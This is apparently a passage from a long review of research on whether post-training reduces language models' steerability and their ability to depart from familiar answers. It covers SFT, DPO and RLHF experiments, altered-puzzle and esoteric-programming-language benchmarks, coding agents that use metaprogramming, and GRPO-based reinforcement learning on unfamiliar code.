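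The experiments used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. None of the test questions appeared in training, and more than half were about work or family, topics that were excluded from training.

SFT quickly made the models much harder to steer. Llama 3.1 could follow both instructions on 88% of questions before training, 27% after training on 48 examples, and 0.9% at the end. Steerability fell as much on questions about work and family as on the topics in the training data, so the models had learned something more general than a set of answers.

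DPO had a similar effect, but the size of the effect depended on the KL penalty. Steerability fell below 25% with β = 0.05 but stayed above 80% with β = 2. (The paper's β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) In both cases, the models chose the trained side almost every time when the prompt didn't name a side. A model can therefore have a very strong default and still depart from it on request.

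In the RLHF runs, the penalty weight β ranged from 0.2 down to 0.001. Steerability on multiple-choice questions fell throughout training, and faster when the penalty was weaker. These scores are less reliable than the SFT scores because the trained models often put little probability on either answer letter. At β = 0.1, the two letters together received only 13%.

The pattern was different when the models answered in their own words. An AI judge rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 fully took the requested side. The average was 6.28 before RLHF, 4.31 after training with β = 0.1 and 5.38 with β = 0.001. More training made the models less steerable and, if anything, the runs with the strongest penalties ended up less steerable than the others. So a weaker KL penalty reduced steerability in multiple-choice answers but not in free text, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

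Dierking and colleagues decided which side imaginary raters preferred instead of collecting human feedback, and reversed some of the preferences to simulate disagreement. With the weakest penalty and unanimous raters, the model's default matched the trained side on 92% of questions. The figure was 93% with a 75–25 split and still 70% with a 55–45 split. This fits the theoretical prediction that reward training can turn a modest majority into a near-universal answer.

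These results show that RLHF can make a model harder to steer, but SFT did so at least as much. One-sided training was enough to cause the effect, with or without a reward. It is less clear how much of this happens in commercial post-training, which combines many objectives, and Dierking and colleagues say their setup isn't meant to represent it. GPT-4.1 mini was still highly steerable on these questions when the experiment began, after all of OpenAI's post-training.

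### The recognition test

A model might not follow an instruction because it can't identify which answer the instruction calls for, or it might identify that answer and still give the other one. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues showed the model a question, its two answers and a description of one side, and asked which answer fitted the description. The model passed if it was right for both sides. When a model didn't follow the steering instruction, they classed the failure as "won't" if it had passed this test and "can't" if it had failed.

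They then trained the final SFT versions of Llama 3.1 further on recognition questions alone. This table shows the averages on new questions.

| Measure | Before SFT | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the right answer for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

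Recognition and steerability both collapsed after SFT. Only about one question in ten was a case where the model recognized the right answer but didn't follow the instructions, so outright refusal explains few of the failures. Recognition training restored steerability almost completely, and most of the models kept their trained default. Steerability also recovered in free text, where the average steering score rose to 6.63, higher than before any training.

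Dierking and colleagues don't claim that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability, and there are reasons to doubt it. The recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so practice on one could transfer to the other. Also, before SFT, the model followed both instructions on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%. It must therefore have followed both instructions on at least 12% of questions while failing the recognition test, so passing that test can't be necessary for steering.

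Many of the failures may also reflect trained responses rather than an inability to recognize the requested side's answer. SFT had trained the model to choose one side's answer to multiple-choice questions of this kind, and the recognition test uses the same kind of question. The free-text results support this explanation. Late in SFT, the models chose the trained side on almost every multiple-choice question, whichever side the instruction named. But when they answered in prose and the instruction named the other side, their average score was 4.89, slightly towards that side, so they could still represent its views to some extent.

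A second dataset fits the recognition explanation even less well. Dierking and colleagues used political questions from Pew surveys to train models towards the majority views of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31% even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so something other than a loss of recognition must have made these models harder to steer. Even so, recognition training raised their steerability to 66%, well above the original 46%.

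Recognition training leaves the one-sided default mostly in place. To change the default itself, Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to the RLHF objective. The developer specifies how often each view should appear, and the model loses reward as its answers move away from that mix. If λ is the strength of this penalty, the optimal share of answers expressing a view is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(β/(β+λ)) × (target share)^(λ/(β+λ))

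In the earlier worked example, ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1 reduced the probability of an unusual answer from 10% to 0.07%. With a 50–50 target and λ = 1, the answer's probability at the optimum is 34%. Two trial runs of a simplified version moved the mix of views closer to the target on one dimension, but the reward still pushed the mix to one side on a second. No one has yet tested whether the method also preserves steerability.

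### Why the cause doesn't settle the kind of failure

If a model follows an instruction before post-training but fails to follow it afterwards, post-training caused the change. This comparison doesn't show whether post-training damaged the model's ability or gave it a habit strong enough to override the instruction.

Dierking and colleagues' models are the clearest example. Training plainly caused their failures, but by the recognition test most of these weren't refusals. The results for GPT-4o and ChatGPT point the other way. GPT-4o could describe the odds it failed to reproduce in its random choices, and ChatGPT could identify rhymes in the poems it had just written. Both results fit the suppression account, which predicts that a model will succeed when asked to describe the answer, but that prediction mostly fails for the cultural questions.

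The ease of recovery is some evidence that the models kept the ability even there. Recognition training used only about 220 to 250 questions per model, and steerability recovered just as well on work and family, which those questions didn't cover. The models seem unlikely to have relearned from scratch what collectivism implies for family life. The failure is perhaps best described as a habit that further training can remove. This is still bad for users, who can change the prompt but can't retrain the model.

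### Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

Altered versions of familiar puzzles also require a model to depart from the usual answer, but the user doesn't name that answer or warn against it. The model has to detect that a changed condition makes the usual answer wrong.

For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. Eleven models released by May 2025 solved the originals almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the variations, often because they recited the original solution. Among five open models, the number of correct answers ranged from 33 for Mistral 7B to 74 for Qwen2.5 7B. Comparing different companies' models can't show which training stage caused the mistakes.

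*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the random-number study, compared models with and without training in long reasoning. One of its puzzles changes Fibonacci's problem about breeding rabbits by making the first pair permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence. Another model was told that a problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but it treated the "not" as a typing error.

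The test has 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered mathematics problems, 34 of them from the AIME, an American school competition. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct, first without long reasoning and then with it.

| Models | Altered puzzles | Altered AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 68, 37 | 43, 30 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off and on | 65, 38 | 43, 21 |
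| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 73, 53 | 51, 47 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54, 51 | 46, 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off and on | 66, 66 | 52, 46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B | 30, 38 | 46, 42 |

Reasoning made three of these models much worse at the puzzles, made little difference to two and helped one. The stated margins of error are about 3 to 5 points for the puzzles and 5 to 8 for the AIME problems. The real uncertainty for the puzzles is probably greater, because all 80 are variations on ten ideas.

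A more serious problem with the mathematics scores is that some of the official answers are wrong. One question asks for the real solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the official answers are 3 and −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so 3 is the only solution. Another question assigns the numbers 1 to 9 to the letters a to i, with a to f consecutive, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The official answer is 1/36, but (1×5×6 − 2×3×4)/(7×8×9) equals 1/84, which is smaller. These are two of the six mathematics examples printed in the paper, and a model that solved either correctly would have lost marks.

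*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* attributes the failures to rigidity rather than misunderstanding. An AI judge concluded that Qwen3-32B understood the altered condition in 96% of its attempts at the puzzles with reasoning on, but only 38% of those attempts succeeded. That looks like the "won't" failure that was rare in Dierking and colleagues' experiment. But the judge saw only the first 15 paragraphs of reasoning and counted a partial resemblance to the correct solution as understanding, so 96% may overstate how often the model understood the puzzles.

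Interrupting the reasoning gives better evidence about what goes wrong. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 30% to 51% on the altered AIME problems and fell from 73% to 29% on the originals. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so it could evidently solve some altered problems that it got wrong after reasoning for longer. Telling it that the question contained no typing errors also raised its score on the altered problems, to as much as 43%. Suspecting an error is sometimes reasonable, since a real user is more likely to mistype a famous problem than to change it deliberately.

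These results don't show that RLHF is responsible, because the paper's "base" models are instruction-tuned models, or reasoning models with the reasoning turned off. A model that has only been pretrained might also give the familiar solution, since the standard puzzle and its answer appear many times in its training data. At most, the comparison could show an effect of training for long reasoning, and the evidence for that is mixed. Two other reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B scored 49% and 52% on the altered AIME problems, slightly above the instruction-tuned version's 46%.

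### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Reasoning helped in a test where the instructions were unusual. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, wrote 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, with instructions that contradict common habits in fine-tuning data. Some require a fixed number of spelling mistakes, code without comments, or advice without lists or paragraph breaks. One requires the model to answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right.

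On the English questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54% and the instruction-tuned version scored 40%. OpenAI's reasoning models scored highest, with o3 at 76% and GPT-5 at 74%. For deliberately wrong answers, the two Qwen3 versions scored 58% and 22%, a much wider gap.

However, the reasoning version did worse on questions with no correct option. One example asks how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days if they make 36 and 40 a day. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. On English questions of this type, the reasoning version scored 6% and the instruction-tuned version 35%. DeepSeek's models showed the same pattern: R1 scored 19% and V3 scored 38%.

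This may partly explain why the two tests found different effects of reasoning. Longer reasoning gives a model more room to check a draft against an explicit rule, such as a ban on lists. But it also gives the model more chances to "correct" a strange condition in a familiar problem, because the condition can look like the user's mistake.

*Inverse IFEval* attributes models' difficulty in departing from their defaults to SFT, arguing that annotators write answers in a standard, idealized format. This version of the narrow-demonstration account is plausible, but every model tested had been through post-training. Without base models for comparison, the scores can't be used to separate the effect of SFT from that of RLHF, or from a shortage of requests to depart from the default in the training data.

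Companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) includes newer ones, such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, but its puzzles are unaltered. Among the 193 puzzles that all nine models could attempt without a technical error, at least one model solved 72 of the 75 riddles. Current models are therefore good at ordinary riddles, but this result doesn't show how often they would notice a changed condition.

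Two earlier studies cited by Dierking and colleagues do compare training stages. Sorensen and co-workers found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base versions across many tasks. Goyal and co-workers tracked how much a model relied on information in the prompt when it contradicted facts the model had memorized, which is close to what an altered puzzle requires. This reliance increased early in instruction tuning and then declined. Instruction tuning may therefore help a model accept a changed condition at first and then hinder it as tuning continues, even without training on human preferences.

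## Tests on rare tasks and unfamiliar programming languages

A model can recite the usual solution to an altered puzzle because it has learned that solution, but it may have learned none for a task that was rare in its training data. If the data-gap account is right, models should do worse on rarer tasks, even when those tasks are no harder.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven simple tasks. One was to decode a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though both are equally easy to undo. GPT-4 decoded one sentence perfectly when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse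 yet." It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

Accuracy also depended on the probability of the answer. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. For the cipher, the figures were 51% and 13%. A lack of practice at the task doesn't explain this very well, because the task was the same in both cases. GPT-4 seems to have tended towards more probable text, which is close to what the suppression account describes.

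McCoy and colleagues attribute the effect to pretraining, which teaches a model to predict probable text, so their explanation doesn't require reinforcement learning. They left post-training out of their analysis because it is much shorter than pretraining. But both models had been through post-training, so the results can't show whether it strengthened or weakened the effect.

A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Both figures were far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them was no smaller than GPT-4's. The disadvantage on rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the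 second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% and 100%), though it used far more tokens to do so. The disadvantage returned on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all began with *i* into reverse alphabetical order.

This is some evidence against the broad form of the suppression account, because o1, which was trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, did better on unusual tasks than models trained with less. But o1 could also work through each problem before answering, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about it to separate the two effects.

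Later models have improved on at least one of the original tasks, counting letters. GPT-4 had miscounted 29 letters as 30, a more common number in text. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six newer models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with extensive reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes either way. This test didn't compare likely answers with unlikely ones, so it doesn't show whether the pull towards probable answers persists.

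### Five languages that hardly anyone uses

Programming languages differ far more in rarity than ciphers do. For EsoLang-Bench, Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short problems and asked five models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or challenges. The languages were Brainfuck; Shakespeare; Befunge-98, whose programs run in several directions across a grid; Unlambda, which has no variables; and Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count.

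Brainfuck shows why these languages are difficult. Its commands move a pointer along a row of memory cells (`>` and `<`), add or subtract 1 (`+` and `-`), and read or print one character (`,` and `.`). Commands inside square brackets repeat until the current cell is zero. This program adds two digits:

```
,>,[-<+>]
++++++[-<-------->]<.
```

If the user types 25, the first line stores the character codes for 2 and 5, which are 50 and 53, and adds the second code to the first cell to make 103. The second line subtracts 8 six times, which leaves 55, the code for 7, and prints that character. The program fails if the sum is 10 or more. The benchmark's version of this problem also includes negative numbers and numbers with several digits.

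GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. For each esoteric language, the table shows the highest percentage of the 80 problems that any of the five models solved, and the number of GitHub repositories tagged with that language.

| Language | Repositories | One attempt | With three worked examples | Best of eight attempts | With error reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
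| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.5 |

Every prompt included documentation for the language. The models solved only problems from the easiest quarter. Worked examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points. In the last column, the models could correct a program up to five times after seeing its actual and expected output.

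Sharma and Chopra argue that the documentation was sufficient, because one of them used it to write correct solutions to most of the problems. They infer that the models failed because the languages were outside the models' training data. But that author could run each program and fix it as often as necessary, while a model in the first three conditions had to write the whole program without testing it.

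### Invalid programs and invisible characters

The kind of failure varied by language. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's programs broke the language's rules and never ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% did, and a larger share ran but printed the wrong output. Sharma and Chopra think this is because models haven't learned the syntax of the rarest languages, while in the more common ones they know the syntax but can't translate an algorithm into it.

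Their own counts don't quite fit this explanation, since Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace. A simpler explanation is that almost any text is a valid program in some languages. Brainfuck treats every character other than its eight commands as a comment, and a program is invalid only if its brackets don't match. Even someone who barely knows the language would therefore find it hard to write an invalid program.

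The failures in Whitespace also seem to come partly from habit. When told to use only spaces, tabs and line breaks, models still wrote English introductions and the markers that chatbots put around code. Sharma and Chopra attribute this to the models having seen almost no complete Whitespace programs. But chatbots probably learn to introduce and format their code in post-training, so this is one place in the benchmark where the suppression account, or the narrow-demonstration account, seems plausible. A base model might not add an introduction, although it might not write a working program either.

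According to the paper's appendix, the worked examples for Whitespace showed how to print "Hello World", add two integers and sum the numbers from 1 to N. All three problems are among the 80 scored ones, although the paper says the examples didn't reveal the solutions to any scored problems. A model could apparently have scored 3.75% by copying the examples, but none scored above zero, so the models' difficulty with Whitespace probably involved more than not knowing how to solve the problems.

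### Models that could run their own programs

In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them edit files and run programs. In every language except Unlambda, the agents worked through the same 80 problems in order. They could test programs as often as they liked, keep files from one problem to the next, and submit up to three solutions per problem. After each submission, they learned only how many of six hidden tests it had passed.

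| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 had solved no Whitespace problems in the original benchmark, but as an agent it solved all 80. In two further sessions, no agent's score in any language changed by more than two problems. The agents' scores differed much more than on a standard test of fixing bugs in Python projects, where all six scored between 73% and 80%.

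Sharma and Chopra described the small gain from eight attempts as evidence of "a real capability ceiling". The follow-up shows that the ceiling applied to writing a program in one go. Repeated sampling failed to reveal what GPT-5.4 could do because every attempt had that same restriction. Taking more samples may therefore not distinguish a missing skill from a suppressed one, since a model can fail every time if the task requires intermediate steps that it has no opportunity to take.

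The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. They tested the generated code and fixed the Python if something went wrong, a method Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. In one session, Opus wrote Brainfuck by hand for the first three problems, but its 1,884-character program for the fourth, adding two integers, failed. It then built a small Python library that kept track of the memory cells and used it to generate a 24,500-character program that passed every test. Opus reused the library for later problems.

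To test how much this method mattered, Sharma and colleagues banned it and made the agents write Brainfuck themselves. GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus's fell from 64 to 27. The ban also removed the agents' command line, so part of the drop may come from losing its other uses, such as automated testing. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust instead of Python also worked. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust, and Opus solved 63 and 55.

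Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with 5 in the original benchmark, where it had five rounds of corrections that showed it the expected outputs. This time, it could test for longer and carry over lessons from earlier problems. So at least some of the original failure was due to the test conditions, and that part can be explained without a gap in the training data or suppression.

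### Advice and working code

The weaker agents might have failed because they didn't think of metaprogramming. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them written advice based on Opus's work. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, build reusable parts and fix the generator instead of its output. In another condition, the agents also received helper code, but no solved problems. The table shows how many problems the agents solved.

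| Agent | Brainfuck: alone, advice, advice and code | Befunge-98: alone, advice, advice and code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12, 12, 64 | 64, 66, 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5, 8, 53 | 11, 15, 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4, 3, 7 | 4, 5, 4 |

Advising the agents to use an unusual method made almost no difference. It should have helped if post-training had simply made them reluctant to use that method. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini apparently couldn't write the necessary code reliably, although they could use it once they had it. Haiku couldn't do much even with the code, and its score stayed near the minimum however many test runs it was allowed.

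This looks like a missing skill, as the data-gap account predicts, but the skill seems to be organizing a long program rather than knowing Brainfuck. The strong and weak agents received the same description of the language, and the helper code gave them a way to organize such a program. The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. GPT-5.4 mini went from 15 solved problems to 64, even though the only code supplied for that language was a small simulator for testing programs and the agents already had an interpreter.

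### Rare languages and languages that are hard by design

On average, the six agents did worst in Brainfuck, although it is far more common than the other three languages in the test and they should have done best in it under the data-gap account. They solved an average of 28 problems in Brainfuck, compared with 38 in Befunge-98, 39 in Shakespeare and 67 in Whitespace. Haiku solved 65 problems in Whitespace and only 4 in Brainfuck.

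The languages' design explains this better than their rarity does. Whitespace has commands to read a number, multiply, divide and print the result. Once an agent has a tool that turns named commands into spaces and tabs, using Whitespace is much like using a simple ordinary language. Brainfuck has no such commands, so even printing a number with several digits takes a long routine. Sharma and colleagues limit their claim about metaprogramming to Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but according to their appendix, Opus wrote an 84-line tool of this kind before its first Whitespace problem. The perfect scores therefore don't show that models can write Whitespace character by character.

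Sharma and Chopra anticipate the objection that esoteric languages are simply hard. They reply that difficulty alone shouldn't push scores close to zero, because AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and found a better way to multiply certain matrices. This reply is weak, because proving theorems is hard in a different way from tracking dozens of memory cells without notes. Earlier in the paper, they say that the languages' deliberately strange syntax matters more than their rarity. They also concede that proving rarity is the cause would require inventing a language and varying how much of it is in a model's training data, while keeping the syntax equally complex.

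Tests on new languages with ordinary syntax come closer to that experiment. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated 227 hard problems into seven older languages and into Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages that had their first stable releases in 2024. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models without documentation. The models solved 59% to 89% of the problems in Python and Java, 27% to 84% in less common languages such as Lua and Racket, and at most 1% in Gleam and MoonBit. This is probably the best evidence for the data-gap account, since Gleam and MoonBit resemble mainstream languages and nobody designed them to be awkward.

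Missing knowledge of this kind is often easy to supply. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on Cangjie, a conventional programming language that Huawei released in 2024. The table shows the percentage of the 155 problems that each model solved.

| Model | No documentation | One search of the documentation | Repeated searches and test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
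| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 40 | 63 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8 | 46 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 59 | 82 |

Claude solved 45% of the Cangjie problems from scratch, so Shen and colleagues go too far in saying that even the latest models don't know enough Cangjie to write valid code that way. DeepSeek solved 40% of the problems with a single search of the documentation, whereas no model scored above 6.2% in the esoteric languages, even with full documentation. The problems and models were different, but the contrast suggests that lack of information is most of the difficulty in Cangjie and only part of it in Brainfuck.

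Results for a single rare language can also vary widely with the tasks. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls FORM, a language for manipulating algebraic formulas, "a true zero-shot language", because no model wrote a valid program for any of 100 tasks without documentation. Yet GLM-5.3 completed 47% of another set of 32 tasks, also without documentation. Those tasks were self-contained and closer to general symbolic programming, while the first set relied more on expressions specific to FORM. The models evidently knew some of the language or could guess it from related ones.

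Worked examples helped in an earlier study but hardly at all in EsoLang-Bench, perhaps because the languages in the earlier study resembled one the models already knew. In that study, which Sharma and Chopra cite, Wang and co-workers tested languages derived from Python, and examples raised accuracy in one of them, Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%. A few examples can show a model how to adapt what it knows about Python, but Brainfuck has no close relative among common languages.

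### What these tests can say about human feedback

The agents' choice of metaprogramming counts against a strong version of the suppression account. GPT-5.4 and Opus had been through extensive post-training, but this didn't stop them from finding an unusual method when a usual one failed. The prompt didn't suggest writing a program that writes another program, yet they did so and produced tens of thousands of characters of code that few people would write.

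Almost everything the agents wrote themselves was ordinary Python, the most familiar language available, which gives the suppression account some support. But this isn't much evidence of learned avoidance, because an experienced programmer would probably also use Python rather than write thousands of Brainfuck symbols by hand.

Comparing base models with their tuned versions would test the effect of tuning directly, but neither EsoLang-Bench nor the agent study included base models. The results would be hard to interpret, because a base model that scored zero in Brainfuck might not know the language, or might not have understood that it was supposed to write a program.

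Giagnorio and colleagues avoided part of this problem. They continued pretraining base models on the small amount of Gleam and MoonBit code available, which raised the score on the hard problems to about 15%. They then took the difference in weights between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base version and added it to the newly trained model, which raised the score to more than 25%. If post-training taught models to avoid unfamiliar code, this should have lowered the score. But adding the difference also makes a model better at following the problem description, and that benefit could hide a smaller harm.

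*SynthCoder* (2025) reports a similar result for C#, which was absent from its post-training data. Two models trained with DPO filled in missing C# code exactly right 66.6% and 64.4% of the time, compared with 61.9% and 61.5% for their base versions. C# is a common language that the base models already knew well, so the result shows only that post-training on other languages didn't damage that knowledge.

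Neither comparison isolates the effect of human feedback, because each combines several changes to the model. They suggest that post-training as a whole can improve performance in languages it didn't cover. They don't test whether reward training can teach a model a language it can't yet write, because that requires training the model on that language.

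## Experiments that apply reinforcement learning to unfamiliar coding tasks

Several research groups have used reinforcement learning to train models on programming languages that the models could barely write or couldn't write at all. They determined the reward by running each program and checking its output, without human raters. If reward training by itself makes models avoid unusual outputs, these experiments should have failed, or at least made the unfamiliar programs rarer.

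### One success in 16 attempts

Most of the experiments used GRPO. Suppose a model writes 16 programs for one problem, and a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. GRPO gives each program an advantage of

(its reward − the average reward of the 16) / (the standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training then makes programs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

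| Correct programs out of 16 | Advantage of each correct program | Advantage of each incorrect program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalize |

With one success, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the correct program's advantage is 0.9375/0.242, or about +3.9. This is nearly four times the advantage a correct program gets when half the group is right. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare correct answer, provided the model samples it.

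When all 16 programs fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problems just beyond a model's ability are the most likely to have no effect on it. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one in 600 groups of 16 attempts contains a success.

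The exact numbers depend on the version of GRPO. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) describes one that skips the division by the standard deviation. A lone success then gets +0.94 and a success in an evenly split group gets +0.5, so the extra weight on rare successes is much smaller.

This is consistent with the earlier result that training favours common correct answers over rare ones when both are available. Here the rare answer is the only correct one, so there is no common correct answer for training to favour over it.

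### Whether the starting model could already do it

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with automatic checks (RLVR) teaches models new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, after comparing models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In their own training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved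 within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. Training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but its average pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

The evidence that coverage shrank is fairly good. In mathematics, it bears directly on the suppression account because reinforcement learning was applied to base models with no supervised fine-tuning in between. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems each model could solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Coverage also shrank on programming tasks, where guesses rarely pass the tests, but those starting models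 had already been through instruction tuning or training on another model's reasoning.

Yue and colleagues' sampling settings may have exaggerated the loss. At each step, the models could choose only from the most likely text fragments that together made up 95% of the probability. If training had made a fragment rare enough, it could never appear, however many attempts the model got. But the trained model still fell short of the base model when they raised its temperature.

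They also claim that the base model could already produce the solutions a trained model writes. The direct evidence is thin, coming from only two competition problems. On those problems, the base model gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more likely solutions.

Adding a weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.001) left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This side result is hard to reconcile with the theory of KL penalties, and it resembles the puzzling result that Kirk and colleagues got with summaries.

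### Gains and losses question by question

The best-known opposing evidence is ProRL, a long reinforcement learning run that Liu and co-workers published in 2025. They argued that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if training lasts long enough. ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It kept a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model.

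Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared ProRL's models with their starting model on 3,404 questions. Most questions were attempted between 1,024 and 16,384 times. For the second version of ProRL, both models solved 2,388 questions, only the trained model solved 48, only the starting model solved 175, and neither solved the other 793. If these differences were just sampling luck, gains and losses should have been about equal, so the set of questions the model could solve probably did shrink after training.

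But the starting model could already solve most of the questions, so it had much more to lose than to gain. After training, it could no longer solve 175 of the 2,563 questions it had been able to solve (6.8%), but it could solve 48 of the 841 it hadn't (5.7%). Because these rates are similar, training seems to have changed which borderline questions the model could solve more than it restricted the model's abilities.

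ProRL mostly improved reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, the starting model was right 12% of the time and the trained model 96%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzle tasks, though, the trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts shown.

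Some of the apparent losses in mathematics may be artefacts of lucky guessing. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved 93% of the 2024 AIME problems and the first ProRL model solved 83%, a difference of three problems out of 30. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so lucky guesses are very likely with that many attempts, and a model whose wrong answers are more varied makes more lucky guesses.

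The opposing views come from overlapping groups of researchers. ProRL shares four authors with *The Invisible Leash?*, whose subtitle has changed from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin".

Wu and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same starting model and the same problems. On Minerva, with one attempt, the reinforcement-trained model solved 41% and the fine-tuned model 36%. With 256 attempts, the starting model solved 63%, the fine-tuned model 67% and the reinforcement-trained model 55%. That isn't surprising, because only fine-tuning showed the model solutions it hadn't written itself.

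### Replies from 2026

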